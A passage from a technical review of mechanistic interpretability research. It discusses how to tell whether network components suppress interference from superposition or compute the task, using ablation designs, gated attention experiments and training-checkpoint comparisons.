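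Elhage and colleagues traced how such inhibition works in one of their own absolute-value networks. Suppose a neuron reads features a and b with weights of 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. If a is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds a correct 1 to the output for a and a false 4 to the output for b. If b is −1, the activation is ½, which adds a correct 1 to the output for b and a false 0.25 to the output for a. Most of the interference therefore falls on the output for b. A second neuron inhibits that output whenever a is positive, which makes the false value negative, and the ReLU at the output then sets it to zero.

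The second neuron's inhibition of b is a clean case of suppression, because a network with separate neurons for a and b would not need it. The inhibition can also remove true signal. If a and b are both 1, the shared neuron adds 3 to the output for b and a separate neuron for positive b adds 1, so an inhibition of 4 would reduce the output to 0, although the right answer is 1.

Other functions need inhibition even when nothing overlaps. The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and a network can compute it as

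XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

In a network that computes XOR, an excitation of 2 and an inhibition of 2 cancel when both inputs are 1. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks on six XOR pairs and found this inhibition in the 12-neuron version, where each pair affected only its own output. In the narrower versions, pairs also inhibited one another's outputs. The total inhibition in a narrow network therefore does not show how much helps compute XOR and how much acts between pairs.

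### Inhibition that reaches many features

In a full-scale classifier, nobody knows in advance which features are relevant to which. Hamblin and colleagues suggest checking whether the same images produce strong excitation and inhibition in many features at once, as they should if these effects come from superposition.

They looked for this sign in the image classifier InceptionV1. For 20 randomly chosen units in each layer, they selected the images with the largest combined excitation and inhibition from the layer before. They divided the number of different images by the total number of selections, which gives a score of 1 if every unit has its own set of images and 0.05 if all 20 units have the same set. The score fell substantially in the deeper layers, but it stayed close to 1 in every layer when they instead selected the images that activated each unit most. In theory, the deeper layers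 should have more superposition, because their features are sparser than the edges that early layers detect.

The shared images might contain many different objects. Hamblin and colleagues checked the images that ranked highly for at least 15 of the 20 units, and most showed a single clear subject, such as a dog's face or a bird. That makes this explanation less likely, but two others remain. One is that a neuron's contribution is proportional to its activation, so an image that strongly activates the whole preceding layer will score highly for most units whether or not features overlap. An experimenter could test this by comparing images that activate the layer equally strongly.

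A task can also require broad inhibition. A feature for dogs' faces, for example, might correctly inhibit every unit that detects a vehicle. Broad inhibition is therefore a reason to test a connection further, but not enough to classify it.

### A network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

A recent dispute shows how easily an experimenter can mistake interference removal for computation. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy network that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. A naive network would compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, and the naive network would miss half of the functions, so its average loss per feature would be 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and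 handled all the features about equally well, so it appeared to compute all 100 functions by sharing neurons between them.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage instead to cross-talk between features. The network stored its 100 features as random unit vectors in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and read them out along the same vectors. All 100 could have been orthogonal, but random vectors overlap slightly, and the residual connection carried the resulting cross-talk past the neurons to the output.

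The target was x + ReLU(x). If the columns of W are the feature vectors, the residual connection supplies WᵀWx, and the neurons have to supply the rest:

x + ReLU(x) − WᵀWx = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW

The matrix M contains the overlaps between features with their signs reversed, so Mx is what the neurons would have to write to cancel the interference. The neurons were also removing interference, which the designers had not intended.

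Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, keeping the ReLU term fixed and varying M. When M was zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When M was random, the loss fell as M's entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew larger. Two random vectors in 1,000 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so the entries in the original network happened to be close to the best size.

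To test whether the mixing term only helped training find a good way of computing the ReLUs, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without the term. The loss immediately returned to the naive level. They also found that the neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M.

The comparison with 0.0833 was also flawed, because 0.0833 is the baseline for a target without mixing. With overlaps of 0.032, ignoring Mx would add about 100 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.033 to the loss per feature. A network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignored the mixing would therefore have a loss of about 0.117. Bhagat and colleagues note that the baseline would need adjusting but do not pursue it.

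They have not fully explained how the trained network uses the mixing. Weights they constructed from M alone also beat the naive loss over a range of mixing strengths, but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs and have no error bars. The case against the original interpretation is still strong, because the advantage disappeared both in networks trained without mixing and in a trained network after the mixing was removed.

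### The same task with a different loss

Removing the residual connection makes the target exactly ReLU(x), but a network trained with squared error still computes half of the functions and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the same network on the fourth power of the error, which heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely.

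They measured how evenly the network spread its error by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error, close to the 1 expected of a network that gets half its features exactly right and misses the other half equally badly. With the fourth power, it was 0.031. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave similarly even errors. The naive network's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

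The trained network gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond when the feature is positive. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to the neurons in its codeword average 0.34, and its weights to all other neurons average −0.02. A positive feature therefore activates its own codeword and pushes the other neurons slightly below zero, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The output weights then combine the outputs of each codeword's neurons to recover the feature's value.

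Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving one feature's hidden activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output switched to the second feature. They also rebuilt the weights from the codewords and three numbers, and the rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

These results support the claim that the network computes all 100 functions by sharing neurons. They rely on a known mechanism as well as a comparison of losses, which the original interpretation lacked. But the network has a single hidden layer and, unlike the designs of Hänni and colleagues, no layer dedicated to correcting errors. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute, so an independent replication would be useful.

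### Two factors and four conditions

Setting M to zero changed the cross-talk but left the ReLU task the same. Narrowing the hidden layer of the absolute-value network was less specific, because it increased overlap and also left fewer neurons for the task. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute logical ANDs, distinguishes the difficulty of working with overlapping features from that of having too few neurons. It gives each feature its own input and output, which largely removes the first difficulty and leaves mainly the shortage of neurons.

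A general design varies cross-talk and task demand independently and ablates the component in every combination. Suppose the component is an MLP layer in a network with 64 planted features. The residual stream has 64 dimensions for low cross-talk and 32 for high cross-talk. The network has to return the 64 features in all four conditions, since cross-talk doesn't increase the loss if no output depends on the features. In the two conditions with the task, it also has to output the XOR of 32 pairs of features. The layer should have the same number of neurons in every condition, and enough that the task never forces features to share neurons.

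The experimenter ablates the layer in each condition and measures how much the loss rises. The table gives invented loss increases for five kinds of component. "Low" and "high" refer to cross-talk, and "absent" and "present" to the task.

| Component | Low, absent | High, absent | Low, present | High, present | Cross-talk effect | Task effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses interference | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
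| Computes the task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Does both jobs separately | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Matters only when both are present | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.19 |
| Matters when either is present | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.105 | −0.19 |

A main effect is the average change in cost when one factor changes. For the suppressor, the two effects are

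cross-talk effect = (0.20 + 0.21)/2 − (0.00 + 0.01)/2 = 0.20

task effect = (0.01 + 0.21)/2 − (0.00 + 0.20)/2 = 0.01

For the component that computes the task, the same calculation gives 0.01 for cross-talk and 0.20 for the task. Ablating either component has an effect of 0.21 when cross-talk is high and the task is present. A trained language model is normally in that condition, so ablating a component there cannot show whether it computes the task or suppresses interference.

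The interaction is the effect of cross-talk when the task is present minus its effect when the task is absent. For the suppressor, this is (0.21 − 0.01) − (0.20 − 0.00) = 0, so the component is just as useful against cross-talk with or without the task. The last two rows of the table have the same main effects but opposite interactions, so the experimenter should report all four values.

A positive interaction could arise because the component removes cross-talk that harms only the XOR outputs. It could also arise because the component computes XOR in a way that the network needs only when features overlap, while other components compute it when they don't. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the component's effect on individual readings. A negative interaction can arise because the loss has a ceiling. If ablation already ruins an output when cross-talk is high, adding the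 task cannot make it much worse.

The interaction also depends on the scale. If the four values were 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, each factor would double the value regardless of the other factor's level. The interaction would be 0.10 when calculated from differences, but there would be none when calculated from ratios. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a main effect. If the four measurements have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.02, the standard error is 0.02 for a main effect but 0.04 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many training runs.

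### Checking that the factors really changed

A narrower stream does not guarantee more cross-talk. Elhage and colleagues trained absolute-value networks with 100 features and 40 hidden neurons on data of varying sparsity. When features were often active, each neuron handled a single feature, and the network presumably did not compute the least important ones. Features began to share neurons only when the data became sparse. The experimenter should therefore measure false readings in all four conditions.

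Removing overlap in one place can also leave the cross-talk that matters unchanged. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version of their network with its features stored in a 1,000-dimensional stream. They read the outputs once with the overlapping feature vectors themselves and once with an exact correction for the overlap, and the losses were within 1 percent of each other. Without a residual connection, nothing bypasses the neurons, so the trained weights can adjust to the overlap in the stream. Neither readout removes the remaining cross-talk, which comes from sharing 50 neurons between 100 features. An experimenter who treated the corrected readout as a low cross-talk condition would be comparing two nearly identical networks.

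Their hand-designed codewords are a more effective manipulation. They built networks in which every feature used five neurons and every neuron served the same number of features, then rearranged the connections to reduce the overlap between codewords. The loss fell from 1.67 to 1.12 times that of the trained network, with the same task and number of neurons. This measures how much the extra overlap raises the loss. To test whether a component reduces that effect, the experimenter would have to add one to both versions and ablate it in each.

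The experimenter should also check that the task requires computing XOR, by confirming that the loss on the XOR outputs rises when the network cannot compute them. Reading XOR from a layer's activations is not enough. Shi and colleagues point out that suitable random MLP layers already make the AND of every pair of features readable, so an XOR readout could likewise succeed on a layer that was never trained to compute XOR.

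### Varying cross-talk without retraining

If the experimenter trains a separate network for each of the four conditions, neurons in different networks do not correspond. The experimenter can compare whole layers but may be unable to find the same neuron in all four networks. The alternative is to use one trained network and vary its inputs.

As with tokens sorted by cross-talk, the inputs should have the same number of active features and differ only in how much those features overlap. The number matters because the loss of Hamblin and colleagues' networks with fewer than 12 neurons rose steadily as more features were active, although their 12-neuron networks made no errors on any combination of inputs.

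Because some features may also be harder to recover than others, the experimenter can use the same features in both groups and change only how they are paired. Suppose features A and B overlap, as do C and D, but A does not overlap with D, nor B with C. The inputs with high cross-talk pair A with B and C with D, while those with low cross-talk pair A with D and B with C. Each feature then occurs equally often and at the same strength in both groups.

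The network with 50 neurons and 100 features would suit this comparison, because the overlaps between its codewords are known. Two codewords share about 0.5 neurons on average, so many pairs share none and others share one or more. The experimenter could ablate a component on inputs from both groups of pairs and test whether the ablation has a larger effect on the pairs that share neurons.

As in the pentagon, two active features can both leak onto a third and cause a false reading there. This can happen even if the two do not overlap with each other, so the experimenter should calculate the expected false reading on every feature before assigning an input to a group.

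The experimenter can also vary the task in the XOR network. The network needs inhibition to get the right answer when both inputs of a pair are 1, but not when only one is. With four active inputs, the experimenter can spread them over four pairs, so that no pair needs inhibition, or put two in the same pair and the other two in separate pairs. But the correct answer has four active outputs in the first case and only two in the second. No choice of inputs can match the two cases on both the number of active inputs and the number of active outputs, so the task effect is harder to isolate than the cross-talk effect.

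Choosing inputs also cannot show whether a component would have formed without overlap. In addition, a network may keep features apart if they often occur together. The overlapping pairs would then be combinations the network rarely saw in training, and a component might matter more for them only because they are unfamiliar.

### Components that do both jobs

The four-condition design can classify a component only if its computation can be separated from its removal of interference. The two can't be separated in the network trained on the fourth power of the error. Its ReLU both computes the target function and silences neurons outside the active feature's codeword, so ablating a neuron removes both effects.

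Removing all overlap as a control gives a mixed result. A network with 100 neurons would still need the hidden layer, because the task requires ReLUs, but each feature would need only one neuron instead of five to seven. The layer therefore computes part of the task, but in a form that makes sense only when features share neurons, so neither "suppressor" nor "task component" fully describes it.

An experimenter can divide such a component's effect by output instead of assigning the component a single label. The experimenter activates one feature, ablates the component, and measures the added error separately on the outputs relevant to that feature and on all the others. If ablation adds 0.15 to the squared error on the relevant output and 0.05 to the combined error on the others, computing the task accounts for 75 percent of the component's effect and suppressing interference accounts for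 25 percent. These shares apply only to inputs with one active feature, because several active features could also distort one another's relevant outputs.

The division between computing and removing interference has to depend on whether the inputs are relevant to the output, not on whether the correct output is zero. When both inputs of an XOR pair are 1, the network needs inhibition to produce the correct output of zero, and that inhibition is part of the task computation. The experimenter knows which inputs are relevant to which outputs in a toy model, but would have to estimate this in a language model.

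Changing part of a component can also be more informative than removing all of it. For example, the experimenter could undo the uniform scaling in the network trained on the fourth power of the error by dividing every output by 0.81. This would restore the true readings to full strength, raise the false ones by 23 percent, and leave the network's computation of the ReLUs intact. The change in loss would show how much the network gains from the scaling. Such a gain would still not count as suppression, because the scaling shrinks true and false readings by the same factor.

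## Training matched models with and without a filter

An experimenter can also add a mechanism that can do little except filter, train the network again from the same starting weights on the same data, and compare the losses. Unlike with an existing component, the experimenter knows what the mechanism can compute because they built it. If the loss is lower with the filter, the original network may have been carrying noise that its own components had not removed. Wang applied this design to attention heads in a September 2026 preprint.

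### Separating filtering from abstention

For the token at position i, a head gives each position j up to and including i a weight and adds up the value vectors it finds there:

output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Wang calls each value vector a read. Abstaining shrinks a head's whole output, while filtering weakens particular reads based on their content. Either can reduce noise, so a gain from a mechanism that can do both does not show which one helped.

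To supply abstention alone, Wang gives each head a learnable number b, called a sink logit:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

The score s measures how well a position matches the current token's query. The term exp(b) acts as an extra "phantom" position whose value vector is zero. Suppose a head scores three positions at 0 because none of them matters. A standard head gives each a weight of 0.33. Adding the phantom with b = 3 reduces each weight to 0.04 and shrinks the whole output by 87 percent. This is not filtering, because true and false readings shrink equally.

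For filtering, Wang uses a gate that multiplies each read by a number g between 0 and 1. He tests two versions:

norm gate: gⱼ = σ(8(‖vⱼ‖/√d − τ))

projection gate: gⱼ = σ(w · vⱼ + c)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), d is the number of dimensions in a read, and each head learns its own τ, w and c. The norm gate weakens short reads. If τ is 0.5, it multiplies a read of scaled length 0.2 by 0.08 and one of scaled length 0.8 by 0.92, which raises the ratio of their lengths from 4 to 44. The projection gate responds to a read's direction, so it can also reject long reads. Both gates start almost fully open, at 0.98 or above, so the model has to learn any filtering.

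A model could also use a gate to abstain, by weakening everything a head reads. Wang therefore compares a model that has both a sink logit and a gate with one that has only the sink logit. Both models can abstain, so he attributes the difference to filtering. That attribution is right only if the sink logit already supplies all the useful abstention. If the gate offers a better way to shrink a head's output, part of the difference still comes from abstention.

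Neither gate can filter interference out of a single read, because each gate scales the read's true and false readings by the same factor. The gates can reduce interference only when a head combines several reads, by weakening those that contribute mostly noise.

### A task with planted features

Wang tested the norm gate on a single head with 64 dimensions. Each sequence contains 64 items, each holding one feature. Sixteen features are relevant, and on average 15 percent of the items hold one of them. The task is to detect which relevant features are present, using a linear readout of the head's output. The number of features varies from one to eight per dimension. With one per dimension, the feature directions are orthonormal (at right angles and of length 1), which gives a control without interference.

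The head could not use attention to exclude the irrelevant items, because its attention keys were random tags unrelated to the features. In the versions with overlap, the directions were random, so each irrelevant item typically caused a false reading of 1/√64 = 0.125 on a relevant feature. If the head weighted all items equally, the false readings from the roughly 54 irrelevant items in a sequence would combine to about 0.125 × √54 = 0.92 times the true reading from one relevant item.

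The ungated head's error grew rapidly with the number of features per dimension. Abstention, through a phantom with b fixed at 0, did not help. The norm gate performed almost as well as an oracle, a head for which Wang set every irrelevant read to zero in training and testing. When he let the keys indicate which feature each item held, the head learned to attend to the relevant items and the gate had no advantage. A filter on the reads is therefore useful only if attention cannot exclude the irrelevant items.

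A threshold on length can separate items that all start with length 1 because the head multiplies each item by a learned value matrix before the gate acts. That matrix could keep only the 16 dimensions that the relevant features span, which would leave an irrelevant feature with about √(16/64) = 1/2 of its length.

### Language models with 10 to 350 million parameters

Wang then trained language models of four sizes on web text, with three random seeds for each version. He trained models with the same seed on the same text in the same order, so he could subtract their losses pair by pair, which cancels some of the random variation. The table gives the mean reduction in loss on new text, in nats, with its standard error.

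| Comparison | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink logit vs baseline | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |
| Norm gate vs baseline | 0.0037 ± 0.0026 | 0.0069 ± 0.0008 | 0.0059 ± 0.0012 | not trained |
| Projection gate vs baseline | 0.0113 ± 0.0029 | 0.0094 ± 0.0011 | 0.0091 ± 0.0011 | not trained |
| Norm gate added to sink logit | −0.0008 ± 0.0013 | 0.0030 ± 0.0009 | 0.0036 ± 0.0006 | 0.0084 ± 0.0039 |
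| Projection gate added to sink logit | 0.0036 ± 0.0008 | 0.0065 ± 0.0016 | 0.0054 ± 0.0012 | 0.0089 ± 0.0027 |

The last two rows give the estimates of filtering's effect. The norm gate contributes nothing at 10 million parameters and 0.0084 nats at 350 million, while the projection gate's contribution rises from 0.0036 to 0.0089. At 124 million parameters, the sink logit and the projection gate together reduce the loss by 0.0106, less than the sum of their separate gains, 0.0143. An experimenter who tested only the projection gate would have attributed 0.0091 nats to filtering, instead of the 0.0054 that the gate adds to the sink logit's gain.

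These gains are small. A reduction of 0.0089 nats lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 0.9 percent. The gains are also uncertain, because with three seeds a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96. At 350 million parameters, both intervals include zero, running from −0.008 to 0.025 nats for the norm gate and from −0.003 to 0.021 for the projection gate. Still, each gate lowered the loss in all three seeds, by 0.002 to 0.016 nats. The norm gate's clearest result is at 124 million parameters, where the interval is 0.001 to 0.006 nats.

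The evidence that filtering matters more in larger models is weaker still. From 124 to 350 million parameters, the increase in each gate's gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of that increase. The largest models also trained on 5.8 billion tokens and the smallest on 0.2 billion, so any difference could come from the amount of training rather than size. Extra capacity is less likely to explain the gains, since the norm gate adds one parameter per head, or 384 in the largest model.

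### What the trained gates weaken

A gate that only adjusted the size of a head's output would multiply all the reads by the same number, so Wang measured how much the gate values vary among the reads that a head combines for one token. In models that also had a sink logit, the standard deviation rose from 0.025 at the smallest model size to 0.150 at the largest for the norm gate, and from 0.050 to 0.204 for the projection gate. For comparison, gate values of 0.4 and 0.8 on two equally weighted reads have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the trained gates do scale reads by different amounts.

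In another control, Wang applied the norm gate to the attention weights and rescaled them to sum to one, so the gate could move attention from short reads to long ones but could not reduce the total. The trained gates stayed almost fully open and brought no consistent gain. Distinguishing short reads from long ones is therefore not enough to lower the loss, and the gate must also be able to shrink the output. This is consistent with removing noise, but also with adjusting scale according to what a head reads.

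At 124 million parameters, token identity explains 77 to 81 percent of the variance in gate values. The gates weaken newlines, punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" the most, and words such as "not", "can" and "which" the least. Reads from common structural tokens might consist mostly of interference, or they might carry accurate information that heads rarely need. Training a model with a fixed multiplier for each token in the vocabulary could show how much the gates depend on content. If that model gained almost as much as the gated one, gate values would mainly reflect which tokens are unhelpful.

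### Gates in other language models

*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (Bu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the projection gate that Wang later adopted. In OPT-125m, the gate lowered perplexity from 15.95 to 15.49, while a learnable sink lowered it only to 15.92. Bu and colleagues say the gate gives heads a better way to do nothing. But a learnable sink also lets a head do nothing, so the gate's larger gain is consistent with filtering. The gate did not improve perplexity in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, where it was 4.52 with and without the gate.

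There is reason for caution in a larger experiment, in which gating helped as much without filtering individual reads. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. A gate on the reads, with one value per head at each position, lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.808. A gate on each head's combined output lowered it slightly further, to 5.792, even though it can't weaken one read and spare another.

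Qiu and colleagues also tried multiplying each dimension of the heads' outputs by a learned number that is the same for every input. This lowered perplexity to 5.917, achieving about 41 percent of their best gate's improvement. Multiplying by a fixed number is linear, and the matrix that follows could absorb it, so the multiplier doesn't let the model compute anything new, although they suggest it helped by adding nonlinearity. The gain must come from easier training or from chance differences between runs, and they don't report how much results vary across seeds. Matched experiments on filtering need the same control, with a fixed learned multiplier in place of the gate.

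### Corrupting what the heads read

A lower loss does not show what a gate removed, so Wang also injected noise into the reads of trained models. For each head and text, he took the shortest quarter of the reads and added noise before any gate acted:

vⱼ + ε m uⱼ

The dose ε sets the strength of the noise, m is the head's median read length in that text, and u is a vector of length 1. In the main version, u points in the same direction as another of the head's reads, almost always one from a different text. The noise therefore resembles real content but is unrelated to the context. The table shows the increase in loss at 124 million parameters.

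| Model | Attention on corrupted reads | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| Sink logit | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| Norm gate | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 | 6.82 |
| Projection gate | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 | 1.89 |
| Sink logit and norm gate | 30% | 0.020 | 0.51 | 5.54 |
| Sink logit and projection gate | 19% | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.77 |

The sink logit protects a model by moving attention to the phantom, so its heads read less of the corrupted material. With the norm gate, heads put more attention on the corrupted reads than the baseline's heads do, yet the loss rises less than half as much at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.8 the norm gate increases the damage, because the noise lengthens the reads until they pass the threshold. The projection gate is vulnerable to noise along the direction it responds to. With noise in the shorter half of the reads at ε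 = 0.4, noise in that direction raised the loss by 0.562 nats, compared with 0.052 for a random direction.

Adding a gate to the sink logit made almost no difference at ε = 0.4, so at that dose the gate's protection largely duplicates the sink logit's. The projection gate helped more at the highest dose, where it lowered the damage from 3.16 to 1.77 nats. At 350 million parameters, it lowered the damage from 5.05 to 1.10 nats. Wang used only one seed for these tests.

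Adding noise to short reads also favours the norm gate, because the gate weakens short reads whatever they contain. The experiment lacks a control that adds useful content to the same reads and checks whether it survives. If the gate weakens the useful content as much as the noise, it is rejecting short reads rather than distinguishing signal from interference.

Wang also checked models trained by other groups. In Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, noise made from real reads did 1.5 to 3 times as much damage as random noise of the same length, at doses up to 0.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink logit in every head, puts 34 to 48 percent of its attention on the phantom, depending on the type of layer. These checks support his account of abstention and the choice of realistic noise. They do not measure what a filter would add to a large model, because he did not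 train versions of these models with and without a gate.

### Reducing interference instead of adding a filter

A component that suppresses interference should become less useful when there is less interference to remove. If the experimenter trains an existing network further to reduce the overlap between its features, the component may keep its old weights for a while, but removing it should do less damage.

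An experimenter could test this prediction on Wang's gates by training models with and without a gate at two levels of interference, all with a sink logit. If loss grows with the square of the false readings, halving those readings should reduce the projection gate's gain from 0.0089 to about 0.0022 nats. Given the variation between seeds in his 350-million-parameter models, detecting that drop would take roughly ten seeds for each of the four combinations, or 40 training runs. His runs at that size took 29 to 47 hours each on a single graphics card, so all 40 would take seven to eleven weeks on the same machine.

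The harder problem is reducing interference without changing anything else. One candidate is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to increase its error. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) applies it to toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. In the networks compared in detail, average interference after adversarial training was about half that after ordinary training. In the image classifier ResNet18, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as an indirect sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real model.

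Adversarial training also changes which features a network represents. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 30 of the 100 planted features were strong and the other 70 were 30 times weaker. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity level tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. A component that processed some of the lost features would become less useful, so it could be mistaken for a suppressor even though it had been computing part of the task.

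Adversarial training can increase or reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it could double the effective number of features in image classifiers with two classes, and cut that number by up to 60 percent in classifiers with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. An experimenter who uses adversarial training as the manipulation therefore has to measure false readings before and after it.

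A more targeted method adds noise along one feature's direction during fine-tuning. The noise is zero when an activation is at right angles to that direction or lies exactly along it, and larger when the two partly align. This pushes other features away from the chosen one. In a toy model with five features in two dimensions, the chosen feature ended up at right angles to two of the others, but the other two disappeared. So even this method can change the task along with the interference. It also stopped working when more than about one feature was active per input on average, and researchers have tested it only in toy models.

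Some overlap between features reinforces the signal, as with the correlated features in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If those features vary together so closely that they effectively need no more dimensions than the network has, there is nothing to suppress. Forcing them apart could raise the loss without making any filter less useful. The prediction about suppressors therefore applies to false readings, not to total overlap.

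### From an added filter to an existing component

A gain from adding a filter shows at most that the network still had some interference to remove, not that any existing component acts as a filter. A small gain is also ambiguous, because the network may have little harmful interference or may already contain components that remove most of it.

Wang's results on abstention suggest a way to tell these cases apart. At 124 million parameters, the baseline's heads put 6.0 percent of their attention on the first position, where the value vectors were only 0.42 times as long as those at later positions. In models trained with a sink logit, the first position received 0.5 percent of attention and its value vectors were of normal length. The baseline had learned a substitute for abstention that was largely absent in models with a built-in mechanism.

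The same comparison could test whether an existing component suppresses interference. The experimenter would measure how much the component reduces false readings and how much ablating it raises the loss, first in the baseline and then in a matched model trained with an explicit filter. If the component suppresses the same interference as the filter, both effects should be smaller in the second model. If it instead computes something the task needs, both should change little.

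Comparing single neurons or heads this way is difficult because adding a filter at the start of training can change what every other component learns. Whole layers are easier to match. The experimenter could also add the filter to a trained baseline and fine-tune the model, so that each component can initially be matched to its original. The filter would have to act on the same cross-talk as the component being tested. Wang's gates weaken whole reads in attention, so they might not change what an MLP layer does, even if that layer suppresses interference within a single activation vector.

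## Comparing checkpoints from one training run

Matched training requires new training runs, but some open models already come with dozens of saved checkpoints. An experimenter can use these to find when a component starts to suppress false readings and what else changes around that time. The timing is evidence about the component's purpose because cross-talk and the model's skills can grow at different times.

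### What the timing should look like

A component that suppresses interference is of little use until features begin to crowd together, so it should appear after cross-talk has started to rise, and its strength should then track the amount of cross-talk. A task component should appear when the network learns the skill it supports, regardless of how crowded the features are.

| Situation | Suppresses interference | Computes the task |
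|---|---|---|
| First appearance | After cross-talk rises | When the skill appears |
| Cross-talk rises while the skill stays level | Grows | Stays level |
| Two networks have the same loss and skill, but one is more crowded | Stronger in the crowded network | Similar in both |
| Experimenter moves it to an earlier, less crowded checkpoint | Brings little benefit | Brings part of the skill |

The prediction about first appearance assumes that cross-talk starts low. Elhage and colleagues asked in 2022 whether models use superposition from early in training or only once it becomes hard to fit more features. If features overlap from the start, a suppressor could be useful then too, and the experimenter would have to rely on the other predictions.

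Skills that the model learns late are the most useful for this comparison. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) tracked features through the 143,000 training steps of Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a token has occurred before and help predict what followed it, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If cross-talk rises near step 1,000, a component that suppresses it should appear long before one that serves induction.

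### Measuring order and lag

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: the initial weights, ten checkpoints up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. At each checkpoint, the experimenter measures false readings on a fixed set of texts, the component's suppression coefficient, and the model's accuracy on the relevant tasks. They can define the onset of each quantity as the first checkpoint at which it reaches half its final value. The lag between two quantities is the time between their onsets.

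Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart give only a rough lag. If cross-talk first appears at the step-2,000 checkpoint and suppression at the step-3,000 checkpoint, they could have started almost simultaneously or nearly 2,000 steps apart. To address this, *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) also used a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the period of interest.

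One training run also can't show whether suppression follows cross-talk by coincidence. The PolyPythia collection includes nine more runs of Pythia-160M with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights. If both orders were equally likely, the chance of suppression following cross-talk in all ten runs would be about 1 in 1,000.

A consistent order fits both hypotheses, since the skill may also arrive after cross-talk every time. Differences in timing between runs are more informative. In a run where cross-talk rises late, a suppressor should also appear late, even if the skill appears at the usual time. With ten runs, the correlation between the onset of cross-talk and the onset of the component would have to be above 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the checkpoints would have to be close enough together to show the differences in timing.

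### Why rising together proves little

Many quantities rise during training, so almost any two of them will correlate. Suppose a measure of cross-talk at six checkpoints is 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and a component's suppression coefficient is 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their correlation is 0.97, but the coefficient grows by 0.2 whenever cross-talk grows by 0.1, and by 0.1 whenever cross-talk grows by 0.3, so the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next is −1.

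Comparing changes removes the shared trend, but the result can still depend on which lag the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter compares each change in cross-talk with the next change in the coefficient, the correlation in this example becomes +1, as if suppression followed cross-talk by one checkpoint. With so few checkpoints, some lag will often fit by chance, so the experimenter should choose the range of lags in advance and test the best one on new runs.

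In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) applied a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what that series' own past allows, to events in the lives of SAE features. In the first 1 percent of Pythia-160M's training, feature births preceded feature broadening at all four layers they examined. One could apply the same test to cross-talk and suppression, but it cannot rule out a third process that drives both with different delays. General training progress could easily be such a process.

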